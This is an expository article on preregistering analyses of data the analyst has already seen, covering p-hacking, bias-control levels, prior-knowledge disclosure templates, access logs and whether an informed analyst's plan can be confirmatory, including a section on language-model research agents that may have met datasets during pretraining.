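# Preregistering analyses of data the analyst has already seen

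## What preregistration protects, and why existing data are different

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses and analysis plan, with a time stamp, before anyone knows the results. Researchers usually file the record with a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov for medical trials or the Open Science Framework for research of any kind, so that readers can compare the finished article with the plan. United States law requires registration for clinical trials. Psychologists, economists and political scientists adopted the practice later, largely because other laboratories had failed to reproduce many published findings. In a stricter variant, the Registered Report, a journal sends the plan to peer reviewers and accepts the article in principle before the results are known, so acceptance cannot depend on them.

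The usual preregistration rules suit studies that will collect new data. But much research uses existing surveys, cohort studies and official records, and the analyst may know a good deal about what they show before writing a plan. A less familiar form of this problem arises when the analyst is a language model that may have been trained on text about the data.

### What a plan fixes

A useful plan is specific enough for a stranger to carry out. *Preregistration of secondary data analysis* (Van den Akker, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial built around a registration template, gives an example plan for testing whether religious people behave more prosocially. The data come from the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which has followed a random sample of people who graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957. The plan predicts a positive association. It lists the twelve questionnaire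 items that will be averaged to measure religiosity, and three measures of volunteering as outcomes: whether the person volunteered in the past year, for how many kinds of organisation, and for how many hours in a typical month. It also specifies two control variables, a rule for dropping respondents with missing answers, and a rule for removing outliers, defined as values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles.

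The analyst could reasonably have made each of these choices differently. They might have used four of the religiosity items, kept the outliers, or left out the control for number of siblings, and some combinations of these choices will give smaller p-values than others. Trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result is called p-hacking. HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first.

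Neither requires bad faith. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) attribute much of the problem to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it. They imagine a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, finds that one improved, and sincerely concludes that it was the one that mattered all along. A written plan guards against this kind of misremembering as much as against cheating.

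A preregistered plan protects the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory analysis. An analysis is confirmatory when the analyst fixed its hypothesis and method independently of the data used to test it. Any other analysis is exploratory. Most hypotheses come from exploration, and there is nothing disreputable about it. Nosek and colleagues stress that preregistration exists to show which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory.

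How well preregistration works in practice is less settled than its advocates sometimes suggest. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies linking brain measures to psychological variables and found that only 26 mentioned a preregistration. Of these, 81% reported a significant effect, compared with 97% of the rest. This difference would be expected if preregistration reduces bias, but researchers who preregister may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Researchers also don't always follow their plans. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* (Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues, 2022) cites an audit of 23 preregistered psychology articles in which all 23 departed from their plans and only one disclosed it.

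### The p-value and the choice of test

The reasons for fixing the test in advance are partly psychological, as described above, and partly mathematical. A p-value is the probability of obtaining data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, were true. If the null hypothesis is true and the test was chosen beforehand, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A researcher who calls results with p-values below 0.05 significant will therefore get a false positive in 5% of such tests.

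That calculation imagines repeating the study many times and applying the same test each time. If the analyst would have picked a different outcome or exclusion rule had the data looked different, the imagined repetitions don't match what the analyst does, and 5% is no longer the error rate. This holds even for an analyst who runs a single test, if a glance at the data suggested which one to run. Nosek and colleagues borrow the phrase "garden of forking paths" for this problem. Nobody can count the paths the analyst would have taken with other data, so nobody can say what the reported p-value means. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed in *False-Positive Psychology* that undisclosed flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data raises the false-positive rate far above the 5% that psychologists nominally accept.

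Suppose a dataset has one exposure and 20 outcomes that are independent of one another, and the exposure affects none of them. Each test has a 0.95 chance of giving a p-value above 0.05, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one outcome looks significant is therefore about 0.64.

Now suppose the analyst opens the file, runs all 20 tests, and registers only the outcome with the smallest p-value. The registry date-stamps the plan, and the analyst then runs the registered test and reports it exactly as planned. If there is no true effect on any outcome, this analyst will find significance at the 5% level 64% of the time.

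A reader who checks the article against the plan will find nothing wrong, because the timestamp is genuine, the report matches the registration, and the analyst ran no hidden test after registering. The reader could correct for 20 tests by lowering the significance threshold to roughly 0.05/20, or 0.0025, but would have to know that there were 20, and the analyst registered only one.

Suppose instead that the analyst runs the same plan on a fresh sample. The false-positive rate returns to 5%. The problem was therefore that the analyst had tested the plan on the data it was derived from, not how the plan was worded or when it was written. The Center for Open Science, which runs the Open Science Framework, calls this "double-dipping".

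The formula's assumption of independence is a simplification. Outcomes in a real survey tend to be correlated, and correlated tests usually produce fewer false alarms than the formula gives. For four independent tests the formula gives 0.18, but the physics paper *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* reports a simulation of its four correlated tests that gave about 0.13. On the other hand, a real analysis may produce more false alarms than the example, which has only 20 outcomes and one way of testing each.

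### Data that many people have already analysed

Secondary data are data that already exist when the analyst plans the analysis, usually because somebody collected them for another purpose. Baldwin and colleagues list cohort studies, surveys, health and crime records, censuses, and financial and environmental data. One heavily used source is NHANES, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of a new sample of Americans every two years. Its 2021–2023 round included over 700 variables.

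The same researchers use such datasets repeatedly. The datasets are expensive to build, no second team will follow the Wisconsin graduates of 1957 from the beginning, and researchers can use one file to answer questions its designers never thought of. A laboratory that runs a long cohort study may use it for dozens of investigations over 20 years. Doctoral students learn the codebook and keep using the dataset when they have students of their own. By the tenth paper, an analyst has a fair idea which variables are related and may well have forgotten where that idea came from. Baldwin and colleagues note that reading other people's studies of the dataset can also bias the choice of analysis.

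Whole fields can end up in this position. Of 95 papers surveyed in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, 43 analysed the same open dataset. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted 2,535 papers using NHANES in 2022 and 5,182 in 2024. Six of the papers they found, all published within one year, tested the same association between a dietary score and chronic kidney disease.

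Heavy reuse of a dataset creates nearly the same problem as the 20-outcome example, even if no single researcher looks at 20 outcomes. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, collected 28 NHANES papers that each reported a significant association between depression and some predictor, such as blood cadmium or an overactive bladder. After they corrected for 28 tests, 13 associations remained significant. That count is rough because the correction is conservative, which may make it too low, and leaves out the unknown number of associations that researchers tested but didn't publish, which may make it too high.

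Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, argue that analysts must count earlier tests even if time has passed or someone else ran them. Otherwise, anyone could avoid a correction for multiple tests by waiting a month or dividing the tests among friends. They also point out that if confirmatory research strictly requires a plan made before the data are seen, every analysis of an open dataset is exploratory unless the analyst registered it before the data were released. Hardly any secondary analysis would meet that standard, and a looser one needs a limit on how much the analyst may already know.

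### What the time stamp stops proving

When researchers register a study before enrolling the first participant, the registration date shows that they made the plan before they wrote the article. It also shows that nobody could have known the results at that point, but only because the data did not exist yet.

Checkers can catch late registration of a clinical trial by comparing its registration date with its completion date. Baldwin and colleagues cite a check of 323 trials published in leading medical journals in 2008, which found that 45 had been registered only after the study was complete. This comparison is useless with secondary data. Participants in the Wisconsin study answered its questions about religion and volunteering in 2004, so any plan written since then to analyse those answers comes after the data, whether the plan is honest or not.

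Mertens and Krypotos (2019), in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, point out that time stamps on the data files cannot show whether the analyst wrote the plan before running the analysis. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, calls the abuse this permits PARKing, or preregistering after the results are known, and says that journals cannot detect it. Where an archive controls access, its administrators can at least certify the date they released the file. NHANES offers no such check because anyone can download the data without registering.

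Deliberate abuse is probably the smaller problem. Far more analysts will have worked with the dataset years ago, or read several papers based on it, and will write their plan in good faith. The registry can certify the plan's date, but it has no record of what the analyst already knew, which determines whether the plan is independent of the data. Guidance for secondary data therefore asks analysts to declare their prior knowledge in the registration.

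### Research agents

Some analysts are now language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model acquires most of its ability in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it processes an enormous body of text, typically web pages, books, scientific articles and computer code. At each step, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the next prediction is slightly better. Whatever the model retains of a particular article or table is in these weights, which nobody can search as they would a collection of documents.

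The training cut-off is the date after which no text entered the model's training data. A dataset first released after that date cannot have been in the training data, but a model with a search engine can still look it up.

A research agent is a language model with tools that can take a question and a data file, plan an analysis, write and run the code, revise it after reading the output, and draft the paper, all with little human direction. Such an agent can p-hack in the ordinary way, and faster than a doctoral student could, because running 20 tests or 2,000 takes it very little effort. The usual remedy, withholding the outcome values until the agent has registered its plan, applies to this kind of p-hacking.

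An agent may also have learned about a dataset during pretraining. For example, an agent might be asked to plan an NHANES study of vitamin D and depression. Maupin and colleagues found three papers reporting that the two are associated in these data, and they cite a fourth in which the association disappears after adjustment for food security and diet quality. If those papers were in the agent's training text, it may be able to choose control variables that keep or remove the association without having opened the file, and a record of file access would not reveal this. The survey data are public, so they may have been in the training text too. *OpenML*, a ten-year review of a platform for sharing machine-learning datasets, describes it as a key open problem for research that models can memorise public datasets or be pretrained on them.

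NHANES released its 2021–2023 data in September 2024, so a model with an earlier training cut-off cannot have been trained on that file. The cut-off still helps less than one might expect, because the model may have been trained on hundreds of papers that used earlier rounds to study many of the same questions in samples of the same population.

Preregistration requires that the analyst not know the results before registering a plan. A human analyst who has never had the file or read anything about it meets this requirement, and a technical barrier around the outcome data keeps the results hidden until the plan is registered. An AI research agent may have seen the dataset, or papers about it, during training. Its weights may therefore already contain part of the answer, which raises the question of what the barrier still achieves.

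## Degrees of prior knowledge, and how a registration declares them

Someone who has read one paper based on a dataset knows less about it than someone who has analysed it for 20 years, but either may still not know what the next analysis will show. Guidance on secondary data therefore has to separate knowledge that rules out a confirmatory test from knowledge that authors need only declare. Some guidance bases this distinction on what the analyst knows about the planned result. Other guidance bases it on how close the analyst has come to the data, which is easier to check but doesn't quite measure knowledge of the result.

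### Direct and indirect knowledge

In their tutorial, van den Akker and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect knowledge. Direct knowledge means already knowing the association that the planned analysis will test in the same data. An analyst can have it without opening the file. The tutorial's example is a researcher who hears at a conference, or reads in a footnote, that two variables are highly correlated in the dataset. A registered test of that correlation would be uninformative because the researcher already knows the result. Van den Akker and colleagues advise such a researcher to give up the confirmatory analysis or run it on a different dataset.

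Indirect knowledge means knowing something about the data that makes one result of the planned analysis more likely than another. The tutorial's worked example, a plan to test whether more religious Wisconsin graduates behave more prosocially, illustrates this. The plan's two fictional authors had already used the same wave of the survey to study personality and had found that agreeable people scored higher on prosociality. Other researchers, using other samples, had found that agreeable people tend to be more religious. Together, these findings suggest that religiosity and prosociality will be positively correlated in the Wisconsin data, although neither author has examined that relationship.

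Van den Akker and colleagues allow a confirmatory analysis in this situation, provided the analysts report what they know. In the example, the knowledge also improves the plan, because it leads the analysts to add agreeableness as a control variable, which analysts who knew nothing about the dataset might have left out. If agreeable people are both more religious and more prosocial, religiosity and volunteering could be associated even if neither affects the other.

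Indirect knowledge can also concern measurement. An analyst who knows that nearly everyone gave the same answer to a question can expect its associations with other variables to look weak. The tutorial lists restricted range, unreliable measures and the number of response options as facts to declare.

Many cases fall between the definitions. Suppose the authors knew that religious graduates volunteer for more kinds of organisation, and planned to test whether these graduates also volunteer for more hours. The outcome is a different variable, so the authors' knowledge is indirect, but they could nearly infer the result from it.

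### How much indirect knowledge can matter

A short calculation shows how wide that middle ground is. A test statistic measures how far a result departs from what we would expect if the null hypothesis were true. In large samples it is usually scaled to follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, when the null hypothesis is true. Five per cent of the area under that curve lies above 1.645, so a result is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds that value.

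Suppose two tests on the same data have statistics Z₁ and Z₂, and both null hypotheses are true. The statistics may still be correlated, because both depend on the same people. If the tests use the same predictor and different outcomes, for instance, the correlation r between Z₁ and Z₂ is roughly the correlation between the outcomes. The analyst registers the second test only after seeing that Z₁ exceeds 1.645.

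If the two statistics follow a bivariate normal distribution, then

Z₂ = rZ₁ + √(1 − r²) E,

where E is a standard normal variable independent of Z₁. Given that Z₁ equals some value z, Z₂ is therefore normal with mean rz and variance 1 − r². It exceeds 1.645 with probability Φ((rz − 1.645)/√(1 − r²)), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve below x. Averaging this over all values of z above 1.645, weighted by the height φ(z) of the curve, gives

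P(Z₂ > 1.645 | Z₁ > 1.645) = (1/0.05) ∫ Φ((rz − 1.645)/√(1 − r²)) φ(z) dz,

with the integral running from 1.645 to infinity. For r = 1 the formula breaks down, but the two statistics are then identical and the second test always passes. Numerical integration gives the other rows.

| Correlation r | Probability that both statistics exceed 1.645 | How often the second test passes, given that the first did |
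|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.0071 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.0122 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.0248 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.0500 | 100% |

The 50% is easy to check by hand. When Z₁ exceeds 1.645, it averages about 2.06. With r = 0.8, Z₂ then averages about 0.8 × 2.06, or 1.65. That is almost exactly the threshold, so Z₂ exceeds the threshold about half the time.

A correlation of 0 between the measure an analyst has seen and the one they plan to analyze means they know nothing useful, and a correlation of 1 means they have direct knowledge. Correlations in between give indirect knowledge, and the false-positive rate rises with the correlation from 5% to nearly 100%. An analyst who switches from one measure of volunteering to another that correlates with it at 0.8 has about a 50% chance of a false positive.

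Prior knowledge is much less of a problem for the Wisconsin paper, because its earlier result and its planned test share neither the predictor nor the outcome. If neither predictor is related to either outcome, r is roughly the correlation between the two predictors multiplied by the correlation between the two outcomes. With invented but plausible values of 0.2 and 0.3 for these correlations, r would be 0.06 and the second test would pass about 6% of the time, hardly more than it should.

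The table applies when the analyst registers the second test because the first was significant, and when the first finding was a fluke. An analyst who would have registered the second test whatever the first showed still has a long-run false-positive rate of 5%. If the first association is real and strong, it would have appeared in almost any sample, so seeing it reveals little about the chance fluctuations in this one. However, a real association can produce a second association that is real but misleading. The control for agreeableness is meant to deal with that.

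### Grading access to the data

Analysts seldom know r, and editors can't observe what an author knows. Peer Community in Registered Reports (PCI Registered Reports) organises peer review of Registered Reports independently of journals, and grants in-principle acceptance to plans that pass. Authors assign their plan a bias-control level from 6 to 1 according to how far they are from the data, which is easier to establish than r. Level 0 marks a study that is no longer eligible.

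| Level | The authors' position when they submit the plan |
|---|---|
| 6 | The data do not exist yet. |
| 5 | The data exist, and the authors can prove that they have not accessed them. |
| 4 | The data exist, and the authors certify, without proof, that they have not accessed them. |
| 3 | The authors have accessed the data but certify that they have not observed them. |
| 2 | The authors have observed some of the data but certify that they have not observed the key variables. |
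| 1 | The authors have observed key variables but certify that they have not run the planned analyses on them. |
| 0 | The authors already know the outcome of the planned analyses. |

A researcher who has downloaded a file but never opened it is at Level 3. At Levels 1 and 2, authors usually have to add countermeasures, such as a stricter significance threshold.

Authors have observed a key variable, in the platform's sense, if they have seen the raw data that will go into the analysis answering the research question. The guidance's example of Level 2 is authors who have seen the response variable but not the independent variables, or the reverse. This is looser than the definition in the table, since a response variable is surely a key one, but the reason is that nobody can work out an association from only one of the two variables. The distribution of volunteering hours doesn't show whether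 religious people volunteer more, although it might influence where an analyst cuts off outliers.

In meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, the distinction between having and not having observed the key variable is less clear. Authors who have copied effect sizes from the published papers count as having observed it, while those who have copied only data from which they must still calculate the effect sizes do not, although anyone who has written down the means of a treated and an untreated group can see which is larger. A meta-analysis can never reach Level 6, because the studies it combines already exist.

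The fictional Wisconsin authors would probably be at Level 2. They have analysed the agreeableness scores, a control variable in the planned regression, but report no earlier work with the religiosity or volunteering items. They also know from the study's online documentation how many people refused each religiosity question and that many gave extreme answers. These are summaries rather than raw data, so seeing them would not count as observation under the platform's wording.

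When different parts of a study are at different levels, the whole article takes the lowest one. If authors plan to combine a sample they have yet to recruit (Level 6) with one they have partly observed (Level 2), the article is Level 2. Pilot studies reported in the plan don't affect the level, because the levels apply only to data that the planned analyses will use.

A study can also drop to a lower level while its plan is under review. Some researchers can't postpone data collection, and if they begin before in-principle acceptance, a Level 6 study drops to Level 3, 2 or 1. Reviewers may then reject it for a procedural flaw that can no longer be fixed. If the researchers begin to discover the conclusions, or even the "likely conclusions", the study risks dropping to Level 0.

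The level appears beside the abstract once the finished study has passed review, and it affects where the authors can publish. In PCI Registered Reports' *List of PCI RR-friendly journals*, 35 journals agree to accept approved articles without further peer review if they meet certain conditions, often including a minimum level. Editors in neighbouring fields evidently disagree about how much prior contact with the data to allow. *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* accepts Level 1, *Cortex* and *Collabra: Psychology* require Level 2, and *Advances in Cognitive Psychology* requires Level 5. *Experimental Psychology* takes only studies whose data do not yet exist.

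The standard preregistration form on the Open Science Framework has a coarser scale. Authors choose one of five statements: the data do not exist yet, the data exist but nobody has observed them, the authors have not accessed them, the authors have accessed them but run no analysis related to the plan, or the authors have already analysed some of the relevant data. The PCI scale concerns only the authors, so it has no category for data that nobody has observed, such as unmeasured museum specimens. Unlike Levels 5 and 4 of the PCI scale, the form doesn't separate proof from self-certification. It also counts calculating summary statistics as analysis, so authors who had computed the mean of their outcome would have to choose the last statement, though they might still be at Level 2 on the PCI scale. The form has no equivalent of ineligibility, so authors can register a plan after analysing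 the data as long as they choose the last statement.

Some journals rely more on disclosure than on a threshold for prior knowledge. *Evidence-Based Toxicology*'s policy, *Our workflow for Registered Reports submissions*, allows systematic reviews even if the authors know the existing data and may be able to predict the result. Authors must declare in the cover letter how far they have seen or analysed the data.

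All these scales mainly measure contact with the data, which is an imperfect guide to what a researcher knows. Suppose a researcher has never requested a file but has read a paper reporting the association she wants to test. Her access puts her at Level 4, or Level 5 if the archive can confirm that she never requested a file. But she knows the outcome, so PCI Registered Reports would not consider her study. If the paper had instead reported a closely related association, she might have kept her high level despite knowing most of the answer. A registration therefore needs to state what the authors know as well as their level.

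### Questions about what each author knows

The template by van den Akker and colleagues has 25 questions. It began at a 2018 conference session, where participants adapted the standard Open Science Framework form to secondary data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Preregistering secondary data analyses*, openness about prior knowledge is crucial for others to judge whether an analysis is valid. Several questions that come before the template's section on prior knowledge also help readers make this judgment. Authors give a personal identifier or web page so that readers can look up their earlier research, and they explain the reasoning behind each hypothesis so that readers can judge whether it follows from theory or from a look at the data.

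In Question 8, each author gives the dates when they first downloaded and first accessed the data, and states whether that access was to the data themselves or only to the documentation. Authors who don't remember the dates estimate them. In the model answer, one author downloaded and accessed the file on 12 February 2019. The other downloaded it around 3 January and accessed it on 12 February.

In Question 17, authors list each co-author's earlier work with the dataset, including unpublished papers and conference talks, and name the relevant variables and survey waves. They also mention relevant work by close colleagues, who may have discussed it with them. The fictional authors report that they presented a study of personality and prosociality at a conference in 2013, and that a graduate student in one author's laboratory had explored depression, alcohol use and general health in a later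 wave. Van den Akker and colleagues think the student's work is probably irrelevant, but they advise authors to include doubtful cases and let readers decide.

The two model answers conflict. Authors who presented results from these data in 2013 can hardly have first downloaded them in 2019, unless somebody else handled the file for the earlier study. This is presumably a harmless slip in an invented example, but it shows why it is useful to ask for the same history in two forms, since a reader can catch the discrepancy without access to the authors' computers.

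In Question 18, authors state what they know that may be relevant to the planned analysis, whether from working with the data, published research or a codebook. They should include what they know about parts of the dataset they won't use. The fictional authors report the association between agreeableness and prosociality, name the variables, explain why religiosity might be involved, and say that they found no association between prosociality and the other four personality traits in their study.

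Here too, the variable names let a reader spot two problems that would have been hidden if the declaration had said only "we know that agreeable people are more prosocial in these data". First, the earlier study measured prosociality by asking people whether they were trusting, considerate and cooperative, and personality questionnaires commonly use those same items to measure agreeableness. The reported association may therefore be little more than agreeableness correlating with itself, and the authors may have learned less from it about volunteering than they suppose. Second, the plan describes the agreeableness score as built from items such as being talkative or shy, which normally measure extraversion.

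At the end of the form, the authors promise that they have completed it to the best of their knowledge and that no other preregistration exists for the same hypotheses and dataset. Without the second promise, an analyst could register several incompatible plans and later cite the one that worked.

### A shorter template

At about the same time, Mertens and Krypotos developed a ten-question template modelled on the short form used by the registry AsPredicted. Four of the questions are about prior knowledge. Authors say how they will obtain the data and whether anyone has explored them before (Question 4), whether they have tried the analysis on part of the data (Question 8), what they know about the data that could be relevant (Question 9), and when each step took or will take place (Question 10).

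The form is quicker to complete but leaves more to the authors' judgement. It has no separate entries for each author and no question about colleagues. But its question about trying out the analysis is more pointed than anything in the longer template, because such a trial can easily produce direct knowledge.

In their example, imagined researchers want to test whether anxious people differ from others in how they learn to fear a signal that precedes an electric shock. The researchers plan to combine two datasets from their own laboratory with data from three other researchers. Under Question 9, they state that the original studies did not correlate trait anxiety with the skin responses used to measure fear. Under Question 8, however, they say that they first ran the planned model on their own two datasets and will verify the results on the combined data, which include those two datasets.

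The researchers now have direct knowledge of that part of the sample. The table above gives an idea of how much this raises the false positive rate. If a laboratory's own participants make up a fraction f of the combined sample, the test statistic from its own data correlates with the combined statistic at about √f. If they make up a quarter of it, r is 0.5. Researchers who went ahead because their own data gave a significant result would get a false positive from the combined data 24% of the time. Under the lowest-level rule of PCI Registered Reports, the laboratory's own data would make the whole study ineligible. Leaving those data out of the final test would solve the problem. Elsewhere in the same article, Mertens and Krypotos recommend doing this by developing the analysis on one part of the data and confirming it on the rest.

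They also draw the line between confirmatory and exploratory work more strictly than van den Akker and colleagues do. In their view, an author who has analysed even one relevant variable has some knowledge of the patterns in the data, so analyses of a previously explored dataset are, strictly speaking, exploratory. They still recommend registering such analyses. By that standard, the Wisconsin plan would be exploratory because its authors had analysed agreeableness.

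### Access logs

Most of these declarations rest on the authors' word. Baldwin and colleagues propose that data guardians, the people or institutions that control access to a dataset, keep an "electronic checkout" record of who accessed which data and when. The preregistration would link to each co-author's record. *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout*, published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, makes a similar proposal and compares the record to a library's list of borrowed books.

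Under such a system, a researcher who wanted to study religiosity and volunteering would write the plan from the codebook, register it, and then request the variables. The guardian would release them and log the date. Anyone could later compare the log with the time stamp on the plan. If the registration came first, the researcher would have the proof required for Level 5, not only the assurance that gives Level 4. According to the proposal, confirmatory research does not require new data if authors can demonstrate that they registered their plans before access.

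A log is more useful if it records which variables each researcher received. If a researcher had used the Wisconsin data for a paper on depression, a log of whole files would show only that she had prior access, while a log of variables could confirm that she had never received the religiosity items. Some data guardians go further and make registration a condition of access. Baldwin and colleagues give the Twins Early Development Study as an example.

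Logs don't record when a colleague passes on a copy of the file, or what an analyst can learn from a conference talk or a published table. Many datasets have no log, which is why Baldwin and colleagues regard self-certification as the most feasible option for now. They add that self-certification becomes harder to rely on when a study has many authors, or authors who have worked on many papers from the same dataset.

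### A published example

Black, Humphrey and Marquez (2023) combined a declaration with a restriction on access in their Registered Report, *The influence of minority stress-related experiences on mental wellbeing*. They used data on 26,042 participants from #BeeWell, an annual survey of young people in Greater Manchester, to compare the wellbeing of transgender and gender-diverse adolescents with that of their peers. When they first submitted their plan, they already had the data from autumn 2021, when the participants were 12 or 13, but the autumn 2022 survey had not begun.

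They therefore labelled their two hypotheses about the 2021 data as unregistered and reported the results in the plan itself. The two hypotheses they registered depended on the 2022 data. The first predicted that the differences in wellbeing found in 2021 would reappear a year later. The second predicted that experiences such as bullying would be more strongly related to later wellbeing in some gender groups than in others.

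Black and colleagues declared their access to the 2021 data and cited four earlier analyses of them. One had already found lower wellbeing among gender and sexual minority adolescents, and they explained how the new study differed from it. Among other differences, the earlier analysis had not examined bullying or similar stressors. The 2022 survey ran from 20 September to 2 December, and the reviews of the plan arrived the following January. The lead analyst had no access to the 2022 data until the journal had accepted the revised plan in principle.

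The declaration helps a reader weigh the two registered results differently. The same adolescents answered the same questions about wellbeing a year apart, so the authors had good reason to expect the earlier differences to persist. The differences did persist, but this was not a risky prediction. The authors knew less about how bullying in 2021 would relate to wellbeing in 2022. They predicted that this relationship would differ between gender groups, but the data did not show the predicted difference. They already held 2021 data on both stressors and wellbeing, and could have tried a version of this test within that year. Readers have to trust the declaration that they had not, although the failed prediction makes it less likely that they had tuned the hypothesis to the data.

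### What authors leave out

Van den Akker and colleagues concede that authors probably can't account for every effect of prior knowledge on their decisions, partly because they are unaware of some of it. A researcher may choose one measure of volunteering over another because it "usually works better", having forgotten how she learned this. The tutorial's remedy is for authors to review their earlier work and think hard about what might be relevant before answering Question 18. Readers can then compare the answer with the list of earlier work in Question 17, and they will not believe an author who lists six papers on volunteering in the dataset but claims to know nothing about it.

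Authors may also lie in their registrations. Van den Akker and colleagues believe that this is rare, and that few researchers would sign a false statement that could count as misconduct. They give no data for either belief. Mertens and Krypotos accept that their template is not foolproof, and give the example of an author who misreports when they acquired the data.

No published audit appears to have measured how completely researchers declare their prior knowledge. The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of disclosure, and it is discouraging. Baldwin and colleagues cite a project that checked 67 clinical trials in leading medical journals against their registrations. On average, the trials reported 58% of the outcomes they had specified and added about five new ones without saying so. Only one of the 23 psychology articles mentioned earlier disclosed that it had departed from its plan.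 Any reader could find these undisclosed changes by opening the registration. It is much harder to check what an author knew beforehand, so there is little reason to expect researchers to disclose that more fully.

A partial audit would be fairly easy. The Wisconsin study asks its users to report their publications and keeps a public bibliography, so somebody could check the earlier work listed in every registration that uses the data against that bibliography. This would expose missing papers, but not unpublished analyses or results that an author had only read about.

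## Whether an informed analyst's plan can support a confirmatory claim

A complete and honest declaration tells readers what an author knew. Readers still have to decide whether the registered test can confirm anything. The argument that it cannot has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A test's error rate belongs to the whole procedure, including the way the analyst chose the hypothesis and the method.
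2. An analyst who knows the result chooses them in the light of that knowledge.
3. The error rate stated in the plan is therefore wrong, and the test is not confirmatory.

When an analyst has direct knowledge of a result, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that her plan cannot support a confirmatory claim. If she registers a test because she saw it give a p-value of 0.03, it will give 0.03 again whether or not the effect exists. But most informed analysts know less than that, and both premises behind this conclusion have serious critics.

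### Whether the choice of hypothesis affects the evidence

In the 20-outcome example, choosing the outcome after looking at the data raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 64%. Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, would count only the tests that bear on the claim being made. He discusses a researcher who tests 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and finds one only for green. If she claims that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne, all 20 tests bear on that claim, and she should have lowered her threshold to 0.05/20. By the same reasoning, a claim about green jelly beans alone rests on one test and keeps its 5% false-positive rate.

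That is right for a researcher who would have reported on green jelly beans whatever the result. But if no colour has any effect, a researcher who reports whichever one comes out significant will make a false claim 64% of the time, however narrowly she words it. Rubin adds that readers could find the other 19 colours in the published data and materials, which is probably true for a small experiment. But the NHANES files list hundreds of variables an analyst could have tested, and don't record which ones she had looked at.

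Other critics reject error rates as a measure of evidence. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence for or against a hypothesis depends only on how probable the observed data are under that hypothesis and its rivals. Suppose a researcher keeps adding participants and repeating the test until the p-value falls below 0.05. If she never gives up, she is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. Yet the likelihoods are the same as if she had planned her final sample size from the start, so someone who accepts the principle draws the same conclusion in both cases. Under the principle, it is also irrelevant whether anyone thought of the hypothesis before seeing the data.

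Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, answers this view in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on her blog, Error Statistics. She says the Bayesian's assessment of the evidence stays the same while the probability of reaching that assessment by mistake grows. She quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who defends likelihoods, as conceding that error probabilities matter in planning a study, though he denies that they matter in interpreting the results.

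An informed analyst faces a problem on either side of this dispute. If she reports a p-value, she relies on error rates, and Mayo notes that even a follower of the likelihood principle can point out that the p-value is invalid. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior probability, which represents belief in the hypothesis before the data, and updates it using the data. If the result has already influenced her prior, she will count the same data twice.

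Karl Popper's philosophy of science seems to offer a better defence. Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, gives Popper's measure of how severely evidence e tests a hypothesis h, given background knowledge b:

severity = P(e | h and b) / P(e | b).

If a result has a probability of 0.9 given the hypothesis and background knowledge, and 0.3 given the background knowledge alone, the severity of the test is the ratio of the two, which is 3. The formula has no term for who proposed the hypothesis, when, or why. Rubin explains that Popper excluded a scientist's private motives from the logic of testing and relied on colleagues to criticize a biased scientist's favored theory.

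The difficulty is deciding what to include in b. If a published result counts as background knowledge, both probabilities and the severity become 1, so the result no longer supports the hypothesis. Rubin describes b as the initial conditions of the test together with theories that scientists provisionally accept, which would leave the result out. But Popper also required the evidence to have a probability well below one half given the background, and it is odd to call a result that improbable when everyone in the field has read it.

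### Knowing a result without using it

The second premise assumes, without enough support, that knowing a result means using it. The philosopher John Worrall distinguishes two ways a result can be new. It is novel in time if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the hypothesis, and use-novel if the theorist didn't need it to construct the hypothesis, even if she knew it. If use-novelty is what matters, a known result can still test a hypothesis that someone could have derived without it.

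Rubin applies this idea to a researcher who finds that people who ate an apple a day for a week were in a better mood than a control group. She then notices earlier work showing that vitamin C improves mood and that apples are rich in it, and she presents "eating apples improves mood" as her prediction. Readers can judge how plausible the hypothesis is from the vitamin C argument alone and then update on the result. The result led her to the argument but isn't one of its steps, so Rubin sees no double counting, even if the researcher conceals the order of events.

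Baldwin and colleagues attribute to Szollosi and colleagues the similar view that forming a hypothesis after seeing the results is not a problem if it follows from existing theory or evidence. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz summarises Szollosi and colleagues as saying that the credibility of results depends more on how well theories explain phenomena than on the correct use of significance tests.

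This is a good objection to the claim that knowing a result always invalidates a test. It also agrees with the error-rate calculation, because an analyst who would have registered the same test whatever the data showed still has a 5% error rate. But readers usually can't tell whether an analyst would have registered the same test.

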